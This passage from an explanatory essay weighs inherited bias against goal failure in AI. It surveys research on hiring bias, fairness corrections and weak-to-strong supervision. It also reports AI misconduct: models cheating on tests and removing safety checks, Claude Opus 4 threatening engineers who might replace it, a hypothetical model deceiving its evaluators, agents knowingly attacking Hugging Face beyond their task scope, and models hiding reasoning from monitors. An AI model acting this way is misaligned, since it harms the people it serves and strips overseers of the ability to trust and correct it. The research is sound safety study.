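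This result closely resembles the teaching control. In both cases, the model learned to do something that would normally be wrong, and whether the effect spread depended on what the behaviour implied about whoever was doing it. The result also makes it hard to attribute the model's misbehaviour to just one of the two dangers. The model learned to cheat because of a faulty reward, which had nothing to do with prejudice. But the effect spread because the model associated cheating with being a bad person, which it had presumably learned from human writing.

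Wang and colleagues found that bad behaviour spread less widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, and studied a relative of o3-mini that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat about 80 per cent of the time. Neither model gave any misaligned answers on the main test. But compared with models that had not learned to cheat, both were more likely to answer confidently when they lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a task.

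### Stories about AI

If a model can take on a character from its pretraining text, it might also learn from that text how an AI is supposed to behave. Novels, films and research papers describe many AIs that deceive people or seize power. The worry that such text could help produce the behaviour it describes is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus documents written by language models, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174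 questions with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI do something like avoid shutdown or gain resources.

| Training text | Misaligned choices in situations the added documents covered | Misaligned choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

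Adding documents about misaligned AI had surprisingly little effect. The rate of misaligned choices rose by six points in situations the documents had covered and not at all elsewhere. The researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action 50 per cent of the time. The 51 per cent rate could therefore come from a model with no preference. The much lower rates in the second and fourth rows are harder to explain as guessing.

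The comparison between the first two rows is more informative because it concerns text that people wrote for their own reasons. Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, so something in ordinary writing about AI seems to have made the model worse. It is unclear what, because the filter removed about 9 per cent of documents, including both neutral discussion of AI and stories about evil machines.

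The effects partly survived further training in which all four models learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Their models were small, and they trained each one only once. Training on text about well-behaved AIs also did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

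Some evidence suggests that pretraining affects how far later damage spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small artificial system in which the researchers controlled all the training data. When pretraining included more of the bad variant of a task, the effects of later narrow training on that variant spread more widely. The spread, measured relative to the change in the task itself, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

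Anthropic now gives a similar explanation for the behaviour of one of its own models. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when it learned that they might replace it (Euronews, 2026). Models from across the industry had blackmailed fictional engineers in similar tests (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, attributes the problem mainly to tendencies left over from pretraining. At the time, the vast majority of the alignment training consisted of conversations in which the model did not use tools. When Anthropic repeated a reduced version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of such behaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

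According to Euronews, Anthropic has also said it believes the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". The small experiment supports the claim that conversational training had failed to correct the behaviour, but it doesn't identify the text the behaviour came from. Anthropic would have needed something like Tice and colleagues' filtered model to do that.

### Lives by nationality

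None of these cases involves prejudice against a group of people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found something closer to it when they asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Some of the outcomes were numbers of lives in different countries. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders. From these choices, they estimated how much utility a model attached to each outcome. For N lives in a given country, the formula was

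U(N) = a ln N + b

with separate values of a and b for each country. If two countries have the same a, a model will be indifferent between N₁ lives in the first and N₂ in the second when

N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives and both above American lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny having these preferences if asked directly.

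A ratio of ten to one means only that changing the country affected the model's choices as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. This could happen because nationality strongly affected the choices or because the number of lives had little effect. In the second case, a is small, so even a slight difference in b produces a large ratio.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that these results reflect more than biases repeated from the training data. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and the largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1 per cent of the time. When they answered open-ended questions, they gave the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. If they are right, a social bias could become part of what a model tries to bring about, and inherited bias would be very hard to distinguish from goal failure.

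The source of the bias is unknown. Mazeika and colleagues suspect pretraining data, because models from different developers had similar preferences and had learned from overlapping text, but they did not trace the ratios to any particular material. The direction of the bias is also puzzling, since one might expect training text that over-represents Western cultures to make models value American lives more.

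In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute that GPT-4o has such preferences. When they repeated the experiment with an option to express indifference, the model valued lives equally across countries. They also gave five leading models 180 survey questions and varied only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

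This is a serious problem for the original finding, though it leaves the evidence of consistency intact. Someone who had to choose between two coins of equal value a thousand times might always pick the shinier one, and those consistent choices would not reveal anything the person cared about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven newer models. Estimated utilities for countries, religions, animals and policies correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-back choices, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. A ranking that a model does not act on is hardly a goal, though it may still distort the model's answers to questions about nationality.

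### Would ordinary human data do it?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers designed the data to be bad. Betley and colleagues chose insecure code, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for wrong answers, and language models wrote the extra stories about misaligned AI. The experiments show that data can shape what a model seems to aim at, but not that the flaws people leave in data by accident have the same effect.

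Wang and colleagues tested this with real human mistakes, including 6,000 insecure functions from public software and about 5,000 poor answers to maths problems. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on these produced some misaligned answers, but mainly in models that had also become incoherent. Once the researchers excluded those models, the rate was below 1 per cent for every data set. The flawed data was only slightly and inconsistently worse than sound human data, and neither did much to activate the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues do not rule out that more clearly malicious human writing could cause real emergent misalignment.

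Vetter and colleagues looked for that kind of writing by searching a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment. They found many about villains, domination and abuse, often from blogs or fan sites. For three features, they turned the most misaligned documents into answers to matching questions, tidying the text but keeping its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these produced misaligned answers at most 4.6 per cent of the time, and about a third of the answers in the run with that rate were incoherent. They then had a language model write new questions and answers on the same themes. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.0 per cent when the model-written examples were based on random documents.

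The themes of the human writing therefore mattered only when a language model had put them into its own words. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the question-and-answer format or something about how language models write. These themes may still affect models indirectly, because developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, and that text may repeat what people wrote.

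Ordinary prejudice is a different kind of flaw. If the account based on characters is right, the effect of prejudiced data should depend on what kinds of people would produce it. Many people who mark down women's CVs are decent in other ways, so prejudiced hiring ratings, like code from a careless programmer, might be weak evidence of a villain. A model trained on them would then become unfair in hiring but change little elsewhere. Openly hateful remarks may be more typical of people who are hostile in general, so training on them could change a model's behavior more widely. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one model on people's real ratings of job applicants and another on corrected ratings of the same applicants, then asking both for advice about money and medicine, and asking what they would do with power.

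## Does greater capability reduce inherited bias or make it more dangerous?

Greater capability could plausibly reduce inherited bias that comes from a shortage of examples, since better models make fewer mistakes. But when the labels are flawed, training rewards a model for reproducing them, and a more capable model may do so more exactly.

Harm can also grow without any change in how well a system copies. More people may come to rely on the same model, which spreads both inherited bias and goal failure. A system may also get better at pursuing a faulty objective, which makes goal failure worse. Whether capability makes copying worse is contested. There is a well-known argument that it does, but in one set of experiments stronger models copied less.

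### Learning what people would say

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. It argues in item 20 that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts their errors. A system that learns perfectly from human feedback therefore learns a distorted version of what people want.

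Suppose raters check answers to factual questions and tend to mark long answers as correct even when they are wrong. A model could learn that correct answers score well, or that both correct answers and long answers do. The second rule has a lower loss. A weak model might never learn it, but a strong one probably will. If the raters' mistakes were random, even a strong model would have no such rule to learn.

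*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a more elaborate hypothetical case. An AI runs a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for a person to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the forecast looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking forecasts.

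Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. But to predict the picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the camera no longer shows the room. So the owners add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple scenarios in which a weaker AI ran the vault and people could tell what had happened.

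Two quite different reporters would do well in this training. Christiano and colleagues call the first the direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The second, the human simulator, works out what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree in simple scenarios, but when the AI fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone while the simulator reports that it is still there.

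If every training label is correct, the two reporters have the same loss, just as the two goals did in CoinRun. But if people sometimes mislabel a video, training favours the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 100 wrong because of a misleading camera angle. The simulator's answers match all 10,000 labels, while the translator's differ from the 100 wrong ones. The same bad outcome can therefore come from faulty human labels or from goal misgeneralisation, and faulty labels make it more likely.

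Capability matters here because simulating a person is hard. A small model could not do it well enough to outperform honest translation, but a model that can predict how people see and reason, and when they are fooled, could. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes some entrants' proposals for detecting such simulation by comparing a reporter with another model that is known to predict human behaviour, since a reporter that simulates a person would have to do similar computations.

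Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) extends the argument from models that answer questions to models that act. In its thought experiment, a company called Magma uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on a huge range of tasks, until it can do scientific research by itself. When Alex knows that its evaluators are wrong about something, it gets less reward for telling the truth than for repeating what they believe. Alex also understands what influences its evaluators, much as an associate at a law firm understands that drinking with colleagues affects who makes partner. Cotra expects Alex to learn to look as good as possible to them, and to disregard what they intended whenever that increases its reward. More thoughtful evaluators would change which deceptions work. Honesty could at best get as much reward as this strategy, and only if deception never increased reward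 anywhere in training.

Cotra assumes that Magma, the AI company in her story, races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only obvious precautions. She says the story is very unlikely to happen in exactly this form.

The short version of the argument also leaves out a step. One item in MIRI's essay *AGI Ruin* claims that perfectly learning and maximising the rewards people assign would kill them. A forum post, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, opens with a reader who could not understand this item and asked what was missing. The confusion seems fair, because a model that has learned its raters' fondness for long answers will write long answers, which is not lethal. Catastrophe requires the system to search so widely for high ratings that it finds outcomes people misjudge disastrously. *AGI Ruin* supplies this step two items earlier, where it points out that one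 way to get a high reward is to deceive or replace the people who give it. But that step depends on powerful optimisation, and accurately copying human error is not enough.

### Students that outdo their teachers

Strong models don't always copy the mistakes in their training labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found that models often outperform the source of their labels. They were studying how people might supervise systems smarter than themselves. Since no such systems were available, they used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included.

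They compared this "student" with its weak supervisor and with a copy of the large model trained on correct labels, which served as a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

In one smaller experiment, an old image classifier that was right 56.6 per cent of the time labelled pictures to train a stronger model. The stronger model reached 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9. It recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the classifier and the ceiling, or about 42 per cent, whereas a model that merely imitated the classifier would have recovered none.

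The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the figure ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst on the task most like chatbot training, predicting which answers people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10 per cent.

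Burns and colleagues think the students did well because they already had the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. They therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even where the label disagrees. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

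The researchers also measured copying directly by checking how often a student gave the same answer as its supervisor on questions the supervisor got wrong. The students copied some of these errors, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn the errors and training pushed them to do so. The human-simulator argument would lead one to expect larger students to copy more.

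Other results in the same paper are less comforting. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels would lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly.

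The kind of error also mattered a great deal. The researchers made several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes in different places. When the mistakes were random, students could largely ignore them. When the mistakes fell on the longest questions, a very easy pattern to learn, students picked them up much faster than a small model's natural mistakes. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's label to the end of every question, which made it trivial to copy. Average recovery fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The confidence term raised the average only to 4.6 per cent, with wide variation between tasks.

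So the experiments are encouraging about errors that are hard for a large model to imitate, as a small model's quirks seem to be. Human prejudice may be easier to imitate, because "mark down women's CVs" is about as simple a rule as "get the long questions wrong", and a language model is trained on a vast amount of text by people who think that way. Burns and colleagues call this an important difference between their set-up and the future problem, since later models will probably represent human behaviour very well. They describe their task as an especially difficult form of removing bias, in which nobody knows the bias in advance.

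They also worry that their language models had an unfair advantage, because the models had read text by people who could do the tasks better than the weak supervisor could. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student model had learned from pictures without labels.

### Why the strongest student might copy the most

Theorists have since tried to explain when a student will beat its teacher. One influential result, due to Charikar and colleagues, is set out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025):

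student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and ε is a correction. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.05 and ε 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.16. The improvement comes from the student's failure to fit the teacher's labels, so the formula guarantees no improvement for a student that fits them exactly. The paper criticizes analyses of this type for often assuming that the student can represent the true function, without explaining why the effect usually appears only with a larger student.

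Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the mechanism more explicit. They study students that can represent some patterns and not others, and the simplest version of their result, for a student with one teacher and unlimited data, is

student's error = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

Here f is the truth, e is the teacher's error, P keeps the part of a pattern that the student can represent, and Q keeps the rest. The student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent, and also misses any part of the truth that it cannot. Li and Cai give an example with two cases that differ only in whether the student can represent the largest part of the teacher's error. The teacher's average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 6 when it can represent that part and 3 when it cannot.

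The formula can easily be used to compare students of different strengths, though it does not make that comparison itself. For example, a teacher might have an error of 5, of which 1 is crude (such as marking down anyone from a women's college) and 4 is subtle, depending on combinations of hobbies and turns of phrase.

| Student | Truth it cannot represent | Teacher's error it can represent | Student's total error |
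|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Large | 0 | 5 | 5 |

These invented numbers show how greater capability could help and then hurt. The medium student can represent the whole truth but only the crude prejudice. The large student can represent everything, so it ends up exactly as biased as its teacher.

Li and Cai's student models are much simpler than a language model, and with limited data a large model may learn the truth long before it learns its teacher's subtler errors. That would reconcile the formula with Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied fewer errors. Whether a model inherits an error then depends on whether the error or the truth is easier for it to learn, and the model's size does not determine which is easier.

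Other results point to limits. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that, in its framework, training on weak labels does not produce a consistent estimate, one that gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the data grow. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the share of the gap that students recovered fell steadily as their supervisors got weaker relative to them. Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline in chess, but on their language tasks larger students recovered more of the gap, so the decline doesn't seem to be a general rule.

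*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) comes closest to the usual concerns about fairness because its data contain a majority and a minority group. In the earlier example of the cow detector, a cow on sand would belong to the minority. The minority makes up a fraction η_ℓ of the labelled examples the teacher learns from and a fraction η_u of the new examples it labels for the student. If the two fractions are equal, the student outperforms the teacher given enough examples. If they differ, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited examples, and its advantage tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows.

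Because the difference is squared, a mismatch in either direction reduces the benefit of using a stronger model. A developer who collects more minority examples for the student but has them labelled by a teacher that had rarely seen such cases could lose much of that benefit. Liu and colleagues report that experiments on standard image datasets supported the theory. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped, and did not require knowing which group each example belonged to.

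### Social bias in language models

Cotra predicted that ordinary safety training would remove most prejudiced speech from a model like Alex, because developers can see and penalise it, but would not reduce the danger of a takeover. This prediction can be partly checked. If it is right, inherited bias would decrease as AI improved, while goal failure would increase.

Developers have made overt prejudice rarer, but covert prejudice has been harder to remove. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked language models to describe the writers of texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people. The models also matched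 its speakers with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, the answers were much more favourable.

Hofmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes, up to GPT-4. Larger models handled the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. Training with human feedback did not reduce the covert prejudice either, which fits the suspicion that raters penalise the prejudice they notice. A shortage of examples does not easily explain the covert prejudice, since models that handled the dialect better should then have shown less of it.

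In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split. They adapted a psychological test that infers people's attitudes from which words they pair together. Eight models that did well on explicit tests of bias still linked race with criminality and gender with science, among other stereotypes. Such word pairings may matter little in practice, but the models also showed biases when they had to choose between people.

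Audits of hiring have produced more confusing results. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank CVs by how well they match a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of comparisons, and women's names in only 11 per cent. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used several chatbot models to score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. These models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but Black men lower.

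*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports tests of hiring bias in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to pick only the best candidates, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent.

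A model that only learned past discrimination more accurately would not behave like this. Training against prejudice may have overcorrected, or recent text about hiring may favour these groups, but the audits did not establish a cause. They also used different types of models and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of capability, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Still, the change of direction suggests that what developers choose to reward can matter more than how faithfully a model learns from old records.

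### One model, many employers

A model that becomes less biased can still do more harm if enough people use it. Suppose a well-qualified woman applies to ten firms, and recruiters at each wrongly reject 30 per cent of applicants like her, independently of one another. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If the firms all switch to one model that wrongly rejects only 10 per cent of such applicants, each firm makes a third as many mistakes. But the model rejects the same applicants at every firm, so one in ten of them cannot get an interview at any of the ten.

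The contrast is less stark with real recruiters, because they share prejudices and so their mistakes are not independent. Firms also give the same model different instructions. Still, there is evidence of the effect outside hiring. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems that process text, images and speech, and found that some people were misclassified by every available system. Improvements to individual systems rarely made this less common. They mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly.

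This can harm firms as well as applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when competing firms adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement each firm used before.

Greater capability indirectly makes inherited bias more dangerous, because a model that is clearly better than its rivals attracts more users. The same applies to an unintended goal, which would also be present in every copy of a model. Unlike copies of a hiring classifier, copies of an agent can also work together, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

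### Moral errors that last

Raters can be wrong about morality too, and may all be wrong in the same way. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding this than by reporting it. Cotra also mentions plantation owners in the American South before the Civil War, and would be very surprised if today's engineers had no comparable false beliefs.

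*AGI Ruin* gives a reason to expect moral errors to outlast factual ones. A system with a false belief about the world makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief. Training does not similarly correct a system that values the wrong things but does well on its training tasks. A model trained by the medieval Church might still work out the orbits of the planets, since it would need them to predict where the planets appear in the sky. It is less clear what would lead a model trained by slaveholders to conclude that slavery is wrong.

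The weak-to-strong experiments offer limited reassurance on this point. Some of their 22 language tasks were about ethics, but the "correct" answers were people's judgements. The experiments could therefore show that a student model had avoided the errors of the small model supervising it, but not that it had avoided a mistake everyone shared.

On the other hand, moral errors are rarely unanimous. A model trained on everything written by 1850 would have abolitionist writing in its training data. It might represent the abolitionist view as well as the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments represented the right answers to their tasks. Whether it expressed that view would depend on the labels. If raters consistently penalised abolitionist answers, the pattern would be easy to learn, and the student models copied easy patterns most.

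William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) discusses how advanced AI could lock in one set of values for a very long time. Inherited bias and goal failure could contribute to this in different ways. A biased model can help an error persist if people defer to it or train its successors on what it writes, but people who noticed the mistake could retrain or replace the model. A system that pursued the error as a goal might have reason to stop them, according to the off-switch argument.

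The worst case would therefore need both failures, with people supplying the moral mistake and a capable agent defending it. Current models show little sign of holding goals stably enough to do this. But a mistake could also become entrenched simply because people defer to the system and nobody is still looking for it, even if the system is no more goal-directed than the American health algorithm.

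## Do the same remedies work for both?

If inherited bias and goal failure are one problem, a remedy for one should usually work on the other. This test is imperfect, because different faults can respond to the same treatment, but it can help a developer decide what to change in a misbehaving system.

### Correcting the labels

The simplest remedy for a bad label is a better one. Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk patients by predicting chronic conditions instead of costs. They could do this because the hospital had recorded both. An employer whose only information about past applicants is prejudiced ratings has no better label to use.

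Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to recover the right answers from the wrong ones without changing any label. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness condition, such as equal proportions of suitable people in every group. They also assume that raters try to be accurate, so that their labels are as close to the truth as their bias allows. It follows that

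P_true(y | x) ∝ P_biased(y | x) × e^(λc(x, y))

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", x is an applicant's details, y is a possible label, and the two P terms are the true probability of that label and the probability that raters choose it. The function c measures how much a label contributes to breaking the fairness condition, and λ sets the size and direction of the correction. A developer can apply the correction by keeping the raters' labels and reweighting the examples, as Amsterdam's team did with its welfare data.

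In the hiring example, 60 per cent of the affected group were suitable, but the raters marked only 42 per cent as suitable. If each positive label in that group counts 2.07 times as much as each negative one, the weighted proportion returns to 60 per cent:

(2.07 × 0.42) / (2.07 × 0.42 + 0.58) = 0.60

The developer doesn't have to know the number 2.07 in advance. She trains a classifier, compares how often it approves each group, gives more weight to positive labels in the group it approves too rarely, and trains again until the difference disappears.

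She does have to know that the groups are equally suitable, and she cannot learn this from the labels, because accurate raters would also have marked 42 per cent as suitable if only 42 per cent were. If the same procedure were applied to the bank whose second group repaid less often because employers underpaid them, it would push predicted repayment above the true rate. That might be a defensible policy, but it would not be correcting an error in the records.

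The correction is exact only if the bias takes the form Jiang and Nachum assume. Raters who reject 30 per cent of suitable people regardless of qualifications do not quite fit that form. An applicant with a 90 per cent chance of being suitable would have a 63 per cent chance of a positive label, and a weight of 2.07 would raise that to only 78 per cent.

Jiang and Nachum tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20 per cent of the training images to "2", then reweighted the data to push the classifier towards predicting "2" for 10 per cent of images, the true rate. The classifier was then 96.2 per cent accurate, compared with 88.2 per cent without the correction and 97.9 per cent when trained on the true labels. Few developers working with prejudiced records would know the true rate so precisely.

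Results on real records are harder to interpret. In data about crime in American communities, reweighting cut the disparity in predictions from 0.42 to 0.01, but the error rate rose from 11.6 to 30.1 per cent. Errors could be measured only against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, some of the predictions counted as errors are actually correct, and there is no way to tell how many.

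### Constraining the classifier

A developer can also impose a fairness constraint, which means looking for the most accurate classifier only among those that treat groups equally in some stated way. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires that suitable people have the same chance of approval in every group. Equalised odds requires the same for unsuitable people as well.

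*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) examines how well these constraints work when raters wrongly reject some suitable members of one group. Suppose a perfect classifier judges 100 people from that group in the hiring example. It approves all 60 suitable people, including the 42 whom the raters marked as suitable. It satisfies equal opportunity because, in both groups, it approves everyone the raters marked as suitable. But it also approves 18 of the 58 people whom the raters marked as unsuitable, or 31 per cent, while the corresponding rate in the other group is zero, so equalised odds rules it out.

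The paper finds demographic parity inadequate as well. Equal opportunity and a form of reweighting can both recover the best classifier under certain conditions. Equal opportunity works in the hiring example because the raters rejected suitable people at random, so the suitable people they approved are typical of all suitable people. If the raters had approved only people with outstanding credentials, a classifier could treat that small group fairly and still reject most of the other suitable people. The developer therefore needs to know how the raters went wrong, and a stricter constraint is not necessarily safer.

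### When every label is right

None of this would have helped the CoinRun agent. Its rewards were already correct, and no weighting of the original levels could have taught it to look for the coin elsewhere, because the coin was always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues had to add new levels, and they knew which ones to add because they had designed the ambiguity themselves. For an agent that writes software, "finish the task" and "pass the check" may require different actions in situations that nobody thought to include in training.

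An agent can also know what people want and do something else. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". More examples of forbidden attacks might have made this behaviour less likely, but the agent already had enough information about what its designers intended.

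Researchers hope to deal with such failures partly through scalable oversight, which means helping people judge outputs. For example, a second model might flag possible mistakes in a long answer, or split the answer into pieces small enough for a person to check. Suppose raters working alone accept 60 per cent of wrong answers, and the second model exposes half of the mistakes they would have missed. They then accept 30 per cent, so training rewards wrong answers half as often.

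This is a way to get better labels for work that people cannot label well alone, so it should also help with inherited errors, including raters' tendency to accept a common misconception. But if the critic learned from the same raters and misses the same mistakes, the figure will stay at 60 per cent.

People also can't tell apart two systems with identical outputs by getting better at judging outputs. In the diamond vault example, they might be able to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator by inspecting a model's internals, before anyone relies on either in cases people can't check.

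### Editing a model's internals

Researchers have tried internal methods on both dangers. Karvonen and Marks, who found hiring biases of up to 12 percentage points in realistic tests, began with prompts. Every test included one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Adding company information from Meta's careers page still widened the racial gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 points for the model Mistral Small. Three leading commercial models showed no measurable bias when they reasoned in writing before deciding, but the bias returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

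Karvonen and Marks then turned to the models' internal activity. They averaged this activity over artificial texts about white people and again over texts about Black people, and used the difference to define a direction, u. They found a direction for gender in the same way. As the model read a CV, they changed its activity v to

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about white people average 1 along u and texts about Black people average 3, the edit moves every CV to 2. Steering adds the same amount to every CV, so it would leave the two groups as far apart as before.

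In the four open-weight models that Karvonen and Marks edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. An earlier attempt by other researchers had removed only about half of the bias and not carried over well to new prompts. Karvonen and Marks's edit did little damage to the models' general abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

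Unlike reweighting, this method doesn't require any assumption about how many people in each group are suitable. It also doesn't require an explanation of the bias. Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about diversity to see whether it had led the models to favour Black and female applicants, but the bias remained about as large. They only had to decide that race and gender should make no difference, and find where the models represented them.

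This would not fix every biased system. The American health algorithm did not use race as an input, and it would probably have gone on ranking patients by cost even with every trace of race removed. It can also be unclear what to remove. Großmann describes an early study that removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from representations of words, but kept the one between "queen" and "female". The researchers had to judge which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

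Wang and colleagues used a closely related method to suppress misaligned answers in GPT-4o, subtracting the "toxic persona" feature. Karvonen and Marks knew which characteristics they wanted to neutralise and had plenty of examples, while Wang and colleagues could compare GPT-4o before and after they deliberately trained it on bad data. A developer who suspects that a new model has an unwanted goal may have neither a list of possible goals nor a clean copy for comparison. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams uncovered a hidden objective in a model, but colleagues had planted it for the exercise.

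It is also harder to confirm that an unwanted goal is gone than to confirm that a bias is. If a model treats matched CVs alike, it is unbiased in at least those cases, but an agent that stops cheating in tests may only be hiding the unwanted goal.

Goal failure can still be easier to detect from a model's written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and it never mentioned either in its written reasoning, whereas the agent that attacked Hugging Face wrote that it was exceeding its instructions. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a respectable reason for rejecting a CV is easy to invent, but that written reasoning may be more revealing when a task requires several steps. Complicated attacks are tasks of this kind because they need planning. Developers could lose this advantage by training models against monitors of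 their reasoning. Großmann cites evidence that such training can encourage models to hide what they are doing.

### Can the remedies conflict?

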